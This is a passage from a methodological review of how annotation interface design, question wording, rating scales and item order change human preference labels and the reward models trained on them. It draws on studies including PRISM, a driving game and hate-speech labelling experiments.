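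The researchers hoped that asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would lead people to base their preferences on change in expected return. Agreement with that measure rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%, which was not significant. The same wording significantly improved the labels' fit to regret, while the question about decision-making, which they had written to favour regret, did not. The rewards learned from the "start with" group's labels improved, and those learned from the other group's labels gave mixed results. A developer who rewords a question to emphasise accuracy might likewise lead annotators to give more weight to something else, and would need to check the labels to find out.

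### How firm the small experiments are

Each group had nine or ten people, so one unusual participant supplies about a tenth of the group's labels. The significance tests treat each label or pair as a separate observation, although each person contributed 50, so they probably overstate how well the results would hold for new people.

Some of the reported p-values are also inconsistent with the reported accuracies. For training on partial return, the researchers give a p-value of 0.0012 from Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions. Accuracies of 53.7% on 473 labels and 75.5% on 497 should give a value many orders of magnitude smaller. For training on regret, they report 0.0025, while the accuracies imply about 0.02. Neither discrepancy changes the direction of a result, but the effect sizes are a better guide than the p-values.

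The comprehension checks also make the groups harder to compare. In the training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. They replaced those people until each group had ten. The control group was therefore more heavily filtered than the regret group. With numbers this small, the imbalance could be due to chance, but learning to calculate regret could also have helped people understand the game.

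### Did the numbers inform people or change their weights?

The main objection to the study is that people who see a calculated quantity may learn more about the paths, and so choose differently without changing the weights they use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider a version of this objection, in which the changes to the task taught people more about the game's rewards.

The researchers conclude that any effect of learning more about the rewards was probably small, though they accept that it might be mixed in with the other effects. All the participants whose labels they kept had passed a comprehension test, so these participants already understood the rewards well. And if a group had merely learned the rewards better, its labels should fit both formulas better than the other groups' labels. Instead, each formula fitted the labels of its target group best in the display, same-game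 training and question experiments.

The comprehension test doesn't fully address the objection. It covered what happens when the van hits a sheep or a house, and whether driving through a roadblock is ever worthwhile. Someone could answer every question correctly without knowing the best route from a particular street. The researchers designed the game so that bad moves are easy to recognise but the best moves are usually hard to find. With the regret display, people didn't have to work out the best moves themselves.

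A rater may care equally about the reward collected and the value at the end, but be unable to work out that value. If she treats both final positions in the example as equally good, she compares only the rewards, −3 and −2, and picks the coin. If the display shows the best score still possible after each path, 46 and 42, she picks the path towards the destination, though her weights haven't changed. Like the students who learned the range of an unfamiliar test, she uses a quantity once she can judge it.

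The same account explains the results for partial return less well. Adding up the points along three moves is easy, so displaying the total gives people little new information about the path. It also gives them no reason to care less about where the van ends up. Yet Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that where the van ended up had much less influence on the labels of people who saw or learned partial return. They judged this by eye from plots of the choices. Fitting the three weights separately for each group, as Knox and colleagues did for their participants, would have measured it more directly.

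The second reply is also stronger for partial return than for regret. In the same-game training experiment, the regret formula fitted the partial-return group's labels worse than the control group's. Better understanding alone should not have that effect, so these people were using the quantities differently. But the partial-return formula fitted the regret group's labels better than the control group's, in both the training and the question experiments. We would expect a better fit to both formulas if people understood the game better or made fewer careless choices. So the evidence for a real change in weights is good for partial return and much weaker for regret.

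Even for partial return, the displayed score may have changed how participants understood the question, not how they saw the paths or what they valued. "Which shows better behavior?" is vague, so a participant who sees a score beside each path may reasonably assume that "better" means a higher score. Her labels would then show a lower weight on the van's final position, and a reward model would learn that weight, but she might still choose the other path if she were driving.

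The researchers could separate beliefs from weights by asking people to estimate how many points the van could still earn after each path, with and without the display. They could also show everyone both quantities and vary only which one appears in large type, although people might still infer from the large type what the researchers want.

### From delivery vans to written answers

The game is useful because the researchers know the reward and can teach it, but this also limits what the results show about labelling text. Participants learned a scoring system and applied it on someone else's behalf, while an annotator comparing two explanations of inflation has no such system. The numbers shown in the game were also exact, whereas a number shown beside a written answer, such as an estimated accuracy score, may be wrong.

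Partial return and regret also give the same ranking in the most common kind of language-model training, which treats each response as a complete episode. The two responses being compared start from the same prompt, so their starting values are equal, and nothing follows them, so their end values are zero. Their regret can therefore differ only through the reward each one collects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to most uses with language models, and expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks.

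An annotator who judges part of a longer task has to choose between the option with more to show so far and the one that may be closer to finishing. For example, one coding assistant may have fixed two trivial errors, while another has changed nothing but has found the cause of the crash. The wording of the question could easily affect which one the annotator prefers. The results from nine people choosing between three-move paths are a reason to test this, but not enough to predict the answer.

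For Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models for text, a language model first wrote notes on each pair of responses that human annotators would label (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The notes gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, which qualities a user would want, and guidelines for judging that pair. The annotators checked and edited the notes while deciding on a label. They had to use a search engine when a task involved checking facts, and had to have a language model run any code whose correctness they were judging. They could also consult other language models, but the final judgment had to be their own.

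Liu and colleagues report that varying parts of their method confirmed the importance of the annotation protocol. They assess the method by the resulting reward models' benchmark scores, which are a sensible measure for a developer but don't show why the labels improved. The search results and code checks give annotators information, while a note that the user wants a concise answer may change how much weight annotators give to length. A language model drafted the list of desirable qualities, so the qualities it listed may also have influenced labels that the researchers describe as human.

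The effect on the reward model is also less direct than in the driving game. In the first stage, Liu and colleagues used the human labels to check the reward model and find its weak spots, and as examples to guide language models that labelled many more pairs. The reward model was then trained on the language models' labels. If the notes led human annotators to give more weight to conciseness, the language models' labels could have reflected that emphasis fully, partly or not at all. The researchers could test whether the list of desirable qualities changed how annotators weighed those qualities by showing it to a random half of them while giving everyone the same search results and code output.

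## Splitting questions across screens and changing the rating scale

Annotators often answer several questions about the same text, and a form can show those questions together or one at a time. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues tested whether this choice changes the labels and the models trained on them.

They took 3,000 English-language tweets from an older dataset, including many on which earlier annotators had disagreed. In late 2022 they recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Each tweet received labels from three people in each layout. This produced 44,900 annotations, each with an answer to both questions.

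| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A. Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B. Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C. Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D. Two passes through all the tweets, hate speech first | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E. Two passes through all the tweets, offensive language first | 59.0% | 31.8% |

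The single screen produced the fewest labels of offensive language and hate speech. Its share of offensive language labels was about 7 percentage points lower than with two screens per tweet. In the two-pass layouts, each label was more common when its question came in the first pass, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech.

The order effect between layouts B and C is less certain. The paper reports a t-value of 5.93 for the 1.4-point difference in hate speech labels, but a simple comparison of the two percentages gives about 2.1. That comparison treats all the labels as independent, and accounting for the fact that each person gave many labels would normally lower the value further.

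Splitting the questions lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive in an experiment that Beck and three of the same colleagues published in 2022, but raised it in the other experiment. In the 2022 experiment, people labelled 40.0% of tweets as offensive when the questions were on one screen, and 35.4% or 33.8%, depending on the order, when they were on two. Order had a more consistent effect on hate speech labels, which were more common when that question came first (46.6% against 39.3% in 2022).

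Kern and colleagues offer two explanations for the low shares in layout A, but their design can't distinguish between them. The hate speech button came first, so annotators may have clicked it and moved on even when both labels applied. This would mostly reduce the share of offensive language labels, which matches the results. Annotators may also have overthought the difference between the categories because they saw them together.

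The tutorial could have encouraged the second reaction. It defined offensive language as falling short of hate speech, but also showed a tweet that counted as both. The layout may therefore change how annotators interpret the question about offensive language. Annotators who see the two options together may treat them as alternatives, while those who see only that question may say yes to a hateful tweet.

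### What the classifiers learned

Kern and colleagues used the labels from each layout to train a separate classifier based on BERT, an early language model. They trained on 2,250 of the tweets and tested on the other 750. The classifiers' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on positive and on negative labels, did not depend much on the training layout. On test labels from all five layouts combined, it was 77.2% for offensive language after training on layout A and 79.2% to 80.2% after training on the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. These classifiers predicted yes or no for each tweet and are long out of date, so the numbers are a poor guide to current reward models.

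A classifier trained on labels from one layout had no advantage in predicting that layout's labels. If the layout had led annotators to rely on very different features of a tweet, its classifier should have learned those features and predicted its labels best. This result is therefore some evidence against a large change in how annotators weighed the features, although noise in the labels could hide a small one. By contrast, the reward models that Bansal and colleagues trained on AI-generated labels did better when the evaluation used the same format as their training labels.

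The layout used to collect the test labels made a clearer difference. Offensive language classifiers did worse than average on labels from layout A, while hate speech classifiers did better on those labels than on labels from any other layout. Changing the form used to label a test set could therefore raise or lower a model's measured accuracy even if the model stays the same.

The layout had some effect on the classifiers' predictions. For offensive language, the classifiers trained on layouts B to E agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was between 0.86 and 0.90) but less closely with the classifier trained on layout A (0.68 to 0.75). Part of that gap could arise because a classifier trained on fewer positive labels predicts the positive label less often.

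### A moved threshold or a changed weight

A yes-or-no label depends on how offensive a tweet seems and on how offensive it must be before an annotator says yes. Adding a threshold $\tau$ to the weighted sum gives

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k a_k - \tau\Big).$$

Suppose a slur adds 2 points to a tweet's offensiveness and each step of hostility adds half a point. Tweet 1 contains a slur and has a hostility of 1, for a total of 2.5. Tweet 2 has no slur and a hostility of 4, for a total of 2. With a threshold of 2.2, only tweet 1 is more likely than not to get a yes. Lowering the threshold to 1.8 makes a yes more likely than not for both tweets, but tweet 1 is still more likely to get one than tweet 2. If a slur adds only 1 point, tweet 1's total falls to 1.5 and tweet 2 becomes more likely to get a yes than tweet 1.

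A moved threshold shifts every tweet's chance of a yes in the same direction, whereas changed weights can alter which tweets are most likely to get one. The overall shares in the table can't distinguish the two. ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, is a better clue because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Across the five training layouts, it ranged only from 0.794 to 0.806 for hate speech and from 0.846 to 0.866 for offensive language. These small differences are consistent with moved thresholds, but they don't rule out changed weights, because two classifiers can have the same ROC-AUC and still rank tweets differently.

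The labels are public, so a researcher could settle more of this without collecting new ones. She could record which tweets contain slurs and how hostile each tweet is, then test whether a slur raises the chance of a positive label more in one layout than in another.

A shift in the rating threshold matters most for a reward model when annotators judge responses separately. If they compare two responses on the same screen, the same threshold applies to both, so the shift cancels out. But if they rate one response thumbs up or down on an old form and the other on a new form, the difference between the forms can look like a difference in quality.

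### The order of items and the effort of answering

An annotator's threshold can also change during a task. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, summarises a follow-up with Eckman and others on item order. Annotators became significantly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as they progressed, although the effect was small. They may have tired of clicking or become used to unpleasant language. The lower shares in the second passes of layouts D and E fit this pattern.

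This drift mostly adds noise if each annotator sees the items in a different random order. But if they all see the same order, they rate later items as less offensive than they would have earlier. When developers then build a preference pair from two separate scores, the later response can win because annotators judged it more leniently.

In another of Beck's experiments, annotators checked values that the researchers presented as AI-generated, and were less likely to correct a value when flagging an error required typing in the right one. A similar form for rating language-model responses could make accuracy appear to matter less to annotators than it does. An annotator may suspect that a date is wrong but leave it unmarked to avoid looking up the correct one, while she can mark down a rude tone with a single click. This is a prediction, since the experiment measured corrections rather than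 trade-offs between accuracy and tone.

### Five answers recoded as three or two

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five language model responses to gender-related prompts. Participants rated every response on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. The paper, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026.

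The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on different versions of these data. Most experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' outputs from 0 to 1. Training on toxicity ratings reduced this score by 0.242 when the ratings used a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a two-point scale.

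Ali and colleagues describe the five-point scale as 22% more effective than the two-point scale (p = 0.0141). They call its advantage over the three-point scale marginal but report almost the same p-value for that smaller difference (p = 0.0140), so one of the figures may be a misprint.

The experiment does not test how presenting a different scale affects ratings, because everyone answered on the five-point scale. Ali and colleagues explain in their appendix that they converted these ratings into the shorter scales afterwards. They merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. They recommend that future studies collect ratings on each scale directly.

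The recoding leaves fewer distinctions between responses. Five possible answers form ten pairs of different answers, and each pair could make one response the winner. Merging the answers into three leaves eight of these pairs, and dropping the neutral ratings leaves four. The winner stays the same in every remaining pair, so recoding can delete a preference but can't reverse it. But a person who sees only "agree" and "disagree" on the screen has to decide what to do with a response she would have rated neutral.

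Deleting preferences may still change what a model learns. If slurs mainly separate "agree" from "strongly agree" on toxicity, the two-point data contain less evidence about slurs. A reward model might then weight slurs differently, even though the annotators weight them the same as before.

The other choices in the study had effects of their own.

| Choice | Comparison | Difference in the fine-tuned models' scores |
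|---|---|---|
| Scale length | Five points against two | 0.044 less toxicity |
| Handling disagreement | All ratings against a majority vote | 0.084 less toxicity |
| Whose ratings | Women against men | 0.035 less toxicity |
| | Liberals against conservatives | 0.049 more emotional awareness |
| | White against Black participants | 0.046 more emotional awareness |
| Optimisation method | DPO against GRPO | 0.139 less toxicity |

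GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) trains a model on numerical rewards for several responses at a time. Everyone used the same form, so the differences by group reflect who did the rating.

The advantage of keeping all the ratings is harder to interpret. Raters gave differing answers about 85% of the time, so training only on unanimous ratings left little data and reduced toxicity by just 0.039. The amount of data doesn't fully explain these differences. Averaging and majority voting both leave one label per response, yet averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229 and majority voting by 0.158. With about three raters and five possible answers, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. This may be why majority voting did little better than picking one person's rating, which reduced toxicity by 0.146.

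### When people really answer on different scales

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students each scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with the order of the scales randomised. They could give fractional scores on all three scales, so the shorter ones did not force them to be less precise. Agreement between people and AI judges was highest on the 0–5 scale, so the range of numbers matters. But agreement with an AI judge doesn't show whether the scale changed how much weight people gave to accuracy or style.

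Even the numbers printed beside the options can change people's answers. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) cites a 2007 survey experiment by Tourangeau and colleagues in which labelling a seven-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 shifted answers towards the positive end. A negative number probably makes the lower options seem worse, so people reserve them for stronger disapproval. This change in thresholds could affect a reward model that predicts raw scores, but it wouldn't necessarily change which of two responses scores higher.

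### Adding material to the task

In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 annotators completed an added elicitation step about lived experience, and 44 did not. The first group rated the items as more harmful on average (3.12 against 2.78, p = 0.029). The effect also varied with the subject of the item, which suggests that the step did more than shift the threshold for harm uniformly across items. The extra step could have reminded people of harms they had overlooked or led them to give the same harms more weight, and the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

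Liu and colleagues compared three versions of the annotation task for Skywork-Reward-V2 by the scores of the resulting reward models. When annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also saw notes a language model had drafted on each pair, and 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure with outside tools.

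The same annotators labelled a different subset of the data in each version, and the subsets alone produced differences of up to 0.6 points, only slightly less than the additional 0.7 points from the notes. The larger gain from the full procedure is more convincing, but the tools also gave annotators new information about the responses.

### Left, right and the order of options

The effect of left-right position on human annotators is poorly documented. A limited search found no randomised studies from 2025 or 2026 that measured how position or response order affects people judging AI responses. The closest result comes from Feng and colleagues, who swapped the answers that human judges compared. Their result does not separate any preference for one side from the inconsistency people show when they judge the same pair twice.

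A simple preference for the left would add a constant $b$ to the formula for a choice. If response A is on the left,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + b).$$

With a reward difference of 0.2 and $b = 0.4$, annotators choose A 65% of the time when it is on the left and 45% of the time when it is on the right. The average is 55%, the same as without the preference for the left. But if the interface always puts a new model's response on the left, the labels overstate its reward by 0.4. The relative weight of accuracy and detail doesn't change in either case.

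Researchers have studied the effects of position far more in AI judges than in human raters. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports a similar effect when the options in a five-point scoring rubric are reordered. The direction of the bias differed between judges, so even among AI models, we can't reliably predict one judge's bias from another's. Rotating the options evened out the bias, but it detectably improved agreement with human scores only for judges that were strongly biased to begin with.

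## Stated priorities, ratings and repeated ratings in the PRISM dataset

Developers can ask people what they value in a response or infer it from their ratings. PRISM, a public dataset, contains both kinds of evidence about the same people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. They first asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Other statements covered helpfulness, good writing, safety, creativity, range of viewpoints and fit with the participant's own values.

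Most participants then held about six conversations with language models. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to the participant. After each conversation, participants rated how well the top-scoring opening answer had done on each attribute, and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it. The researchers gave no guidelines about what makes a good answer because they wanted people's own views.

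If stated priorities carry over to ratings, people who put factuality near the top should reward factual answers more than people who put it lower. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the survey answers and what people reported after each conversation. But PRISM didn't test the effect of format experimentally. Everyone took the survey first, and it asked about AI in general, while participants later rated particular answers to their own questions. Any of these differences could cause a mismatch.

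### Estimating weights within one prompt

In a working paper from October 2026, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings of opening answers by 1,396 of the participants. They compared answers to the same prompt, so a generous rater or an easy question couldn't distort the weights. They modelled the score that a person gives an answer as

$$\text{score} = C + \sum_k w_k x_k + M + P + e.$$

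Here $C$ captures whatever the answers in one conversation have in common, $M$ is the effect of the model that wrote the answer, $P$ is the effect of the answer's position on the screen, and $e$ is error. Each feature $x_k$ is measured in standard deviations, so the weight $w_k$ is the change in rating points associated with an increase of one standard deviation in that feature.

They then let each weight depend on the person's stated priorities by replacing $w_k$ with $w_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$. $S_{ik}$ is how important person $i$ called attribute $k$ compared with the other attributes, in standard deviations of that person's own answers. A relative measure helps because most people call nearly everything important. The average importance was 89.6 out of 100 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factuality. If $\gamma_k$ is zero, people who gave attribute $k$ more relative importance in the survey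 don't reward it more in their ratings.

The result depends on how one measures an attribute such as factuality, and Chen and colleagues tried three measures. The table gives the average $\gamma$ over the seven attributes, with standard errors in brackets. The joint model includes all three measures.

| Measure | What it means for factuality | Joint model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.08 |
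| Lens composite | Weighted sum of twelve text features, fitted to how factual people found the answers they chose | 0.33 (0.14) | 0.42 |
| Aggregate profile | How factual other participants found the answers of the model that wrote this one | 0.85 (0.23) | 0.93 |

People's stated priorities had no detectable connection with their ratings in the analysis using text proxies. In the analysis using profiles, people whose stated priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher gave it 0.85 points more weight in their ratings. This difference is clearly above zero but small on a 100-point scale.

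The profiles may just measure general quality, because models that people find factual also tend to strike them as helpful and well written. Across the 21 models, the seven profiles had an average correlation of 0.92. To test this, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, and the average coefficient fell from 0.93 to −0.06. When they removed what the profiles had in common, the average for matching pairs fell to 0.29 but stayed clearly above zero. So people who prioritise factuality seem to specifically favour models that others find factual.

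The researchers' planned test used only the text proxies, and its result was not statistically reliable (an average of 0.09, p = 0.30). They added the comparison of measures later and call it exploratory. The lens composites' coefficient falls between the other two but does not differ reliably from either.

### A mismatch can come from the measure

Suppose the score a person gives rises by $w + \gamma S$ points for each unit of factuality she perceives, where $S$ is her stated priority for factuality. If one unit of the text proxy goes with only $b$ units of perceived factuality, a researcher who uses the proxy will estimate a weight of $b(w + \gamma S)$, so the apparent effect of her stated priority will be $b\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $b = 0.05$, the researcher finds an effect of 0.05 and may conclude that people don't act on what they say they value, even though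 this person did so consistently and the proxy barely tracked the factuality she perceived.

Numbers and capital letters are a poor guide to factuality, because an answer that dates a treaty to 1658 contains as many of them as one that gives the correct year, 1648. In PRISM, the standardised association between this proxy for factuality and how factual people found the chosen answer was 0.01. It was also 0.01 between similarity to the prompt and perceived helpfulness, and −0.01 between cautionary phrases and perceived safety. The associations were somewhat stronger for the proxies for good writing (0.09) and range of viewpoints (0.08).

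The mismatch could have other causes. People may lack insight into what drives their ratings, or their preferences may depend on the request. The profiles may also do better partly because they average many people's opinions, which reduces noise, whereas a text feature describes a single answer. Chen and colleagues accept that their data can't fully separate these explanations. To separate them, someone would have to rate the answers for accuracy and other attributes without seeing the participants' scores.

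The same caution applies to comparisons between rating formats. A researcher who measures accuracy badly may miss a real change in how much weight raters give it. If her measure partly tracks something else, such as length, she may also mistake a change in the weight given to length for a change in the weight given to accuracy.

### What the survey left out

Answer length did not appear in the survey, but it had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and refusals or phrases such as "as an AI" with ratings 2.14 points lower. Among the text proxies, similarity to the prompt had the second-strongest association, at 3.69 points.

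These are associations, so they don't show that padding an answer would raise its score. The models also had instructions to stay within 50 words, and the association with length could be quite different for 500-word answers. Later in the conversation, when both answers came from the same model, the association fell to 1.84 points. This may help explain why Bansal and colleagues, whose responses all came from one small model, found no preference for longer responses in either format.

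People also found longer answers more factual and more informative. Someone who scores longer answers higher may therefore believe she is rewarding factuality, and in a sense she is, if the longer answer tells her more. But a reward model trained on her scores can learn to favour length even where the extra words add nothing.

Written comments were a better guide than the survey to how much weight participants gave length. Participants who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. Comments from the same conversation showed no link, perhaps because one conversation provides little information about a person's weights. Relative priorities over the seven surveyed attributes added nothing detectable. It seems better for developers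 to ask people directly how much they care about length.

### Why personal information helped so little

Chen and colleagues also tested whether information about a person helps predict which of two answers they will score higher. A model that ignored individual differences ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the most helpful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from switching to a more flexible model without personal information. Adding the survey priorities to the text features lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, though this could be due to chance.

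People differed in what they rewarded. In units of each person's own rating spread, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. These people are hard to identify because the median person had only six conversations. Weights estimated from two halves of each person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected even when people differ by this much.

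Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the participants two years later to try models trained on the original ratings. Participants liked a model adapted to their own ratings only marginally more than one trained on everyone's. Both kinds of training made responses wordier, as expected from the weight on length, more flattering, and more geared towards building a relationship with the user.

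The follow-up is also useful for studying formats. After talking to four models, each person ranked the conversations, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much she would pay for each model. A researcher who measured the accuracy, detail and length of those transcripts could compare how much weight each quality carries in the rankings and in the ratings, for the same people and text. That would be a closer test of format than comparing the original survey with the original ratings.

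### How often the same person disagrees with herself

Comparing formats also requires accounting for how much people's ratings change when the format stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues approach this through non-attitudes, which are answers people give without having an opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly correlated. Some people may answer only to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Unlike a constructed preference, a non-attitude doesn't reflect considerations the person found relevant.

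Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where the same person had rated similar material at least 15 points apart. They report 136 such cases among 683 pairs, or 20%. The prompts were identical in all but one of the 136, but both the prompts and the responses were identical in only 65. In more than half the cases, then, differences between the responses may explain some of the gap in ratings.

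The 20% figure is also hard to reconcile with a robustness check in the same paper, which uses the same similarity threshold but lists 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The mean difference of 23.7 points reported for the 683 pairs seems to come from the larger set. A mean of 23.7 across the 683 pairs would require the 136 inconsistent pairs to differ by almost 60 points on average, even if every other pair differed by nearly 15.

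The larger set may not consist of repeated ratings. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations with up to four opening answers each, which makes at most 48,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the check matched only the prompts, most of its pairs would be different models' answers to one question, which people are supposed to score differently. The same doubt applies to the claim that the typical PRISM annotator is inconsistent on more than half (56%) of similar pairs, since that rate is close to the one in the larger set.

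### The 44 identical items

The cleanest cases are 44 pairs of ratings in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. The scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate answer about geocaching at 89 and 15.

These cases show that large inconsistencies happen, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the scores were at least 15 points apart, and they don't report how many identical items received similar scores. People would be very unreliable if there were 60 identical pairs in all, but a gap this large would be rare if there were 2,000.

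Some of the paired ratings may also have been made at the same time, although Ghafouri and colleagues treat them as coming from different occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two answers from the same model at each step, and a model can produce the same text twice. One of the 44 cases is a reply to a participant who had thanked the model for its advice, and it refers to tips on investing her money. It seems more likely that she saw this text twice on one screen than that she got exactly the same words in two separate conversations. If so, her scores of 100 and 50 reflect how she used two sliders side by side and don't measure whether her opinion lasted.

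Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement errors and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. They based this mainly on whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which that rule almost guarantees. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from the scores alone what the annotators were thinking.

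### Different wording or ordinary noise

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for evidence on wording in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a prompt is. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent.

| Pair of prompts | People | Average for first wording | Average for second wording | Scores more than 30 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
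| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

The average scores for the two reactor prompts differ by 15 points, so people as a group reacted to something in the wording. The two app prompts have almost the same average score, yet nearly as many people scored them more than 30 points apart as with the reactor prompts. Those differences went in both directions and cancelled out, so they look more like ordinary noise, or different people reading the wording differently, than a shared reaction to the wording.

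Even the reactor result depends on whether the prompts ask for the same thing. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A careful reader might think the first sounds more like sabotage. A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say independent checks would strengthen the analysis.

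They also ran a survey with 15 people. Across two pairs of reworded items, the average score shifted by 17.7 points, and one of the two shifts was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Only two participants (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart. With so few people and items, the survey adds little evidence.

### Filtering annotators

In the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The filter measures how much each annotator's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, and divides this by how much they vary across random sets of prompts. It does not use repeated ratings.

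An annotator can have a high ratio because she is careless, or because she distinguishes between mild and serious cases. Suppose one annotator gives 20 to a prompt about teasing a cat and 90 to one about torturing it. Her scores within the theme vary widely, while someone who gives both 90 looks perfectly consistent. Removing the first annotator would make the remaining labels stricter, but not necessarily more reliable.

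This also affects how to read the other results. Annotators with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive. It could also mean that stricter people draw fewer distinctions within a theme. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 majority verdicts and using only the less consistent half changed 11, so some verdicts evidently depend on who does the rating.

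### Inattention and better noise models

Inattention could be a simpler explanation for much of this. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with content and wording. This reply is reasonable for the reactor prompts, where the average moved, but weaker for the 44 PRISM cases. Someone who passes an attention check can still drag a slider carelessly when the text is a greeting, and the researchers themselves attribute some of the cases to people not reading the response.

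Another objection is that a better statistical model could handle the noise, for example by estimating the reliability of each annotator and item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but argue that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. They say a developer should discard a rating that reflects no opinion, but should rewrite a question if its wording influences people's answers. This seems right for wording, because a noise model can't correct for its effect without data on which wording each person saw. The disagreement matters less in practice for ratings of greetings, because a model that gives very unreliable ratings almost no weight has nearly the same effect as discarding them.

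### A baseline for format effects

None of these figures cleanly measures how often people change their ratings when nothing else changes, but random error can produce a lot of apparent disagreement. If each score contains random error with a standard deviation of about 8 points, 20% of repeated ratings will be at least 15 points apart. Suppose a person rates two responses whose true values to her differ by 10 points, and later rates both again in the same format. The two rounds will favour different responses about 32% of the time. With a true gap of 30 points, that falls to about 1%.

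This much noise alone could therefore account for reversals on a third of close pairs after a change of format. To claim that the format had an effect, researchers need repeated ratings within each format, from the same people and on the same responses. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

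The weights also need a baseline, because they change with the subject even when the format is constant. In PRISM, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it rose with prompt length. A developer who collected scores for responses to political questions and choices between responses about recipes could therefore find a difference in the weight on length that came from the subjects rather than the format.

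## How a reward model can detect a change in weights

A standard reward model can't represent a format effect, because it takes only the prompt and the response as input. To test for one, a developer has to let the weights differ between formats and check whether the labels support the difference. Suppose annotators compare responses A and B side by side in format $f$, and let $d_k = a_k(A) - a_k(B)$ be the difference between them on attribute $k$. The log-odds of choosing A are then

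$$\log\frac{P_f(A \succ B)}{P_f(B \succ A)} = s_f \sum_k w_{fk}\, d_k + b_f\, q.$$

The weight $w_{fk}$ now depends on the format as well as the attribute. The sensitivity $s_f$ is high when annotators follow their weights closely and low when their choices contain a lot of random error. In the last term, which accounts for position, $q$ is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, so a positive $b_f$ means that annotators favour the left. The Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum is the special case with no position effect and the same sensitivity and weights in every format.

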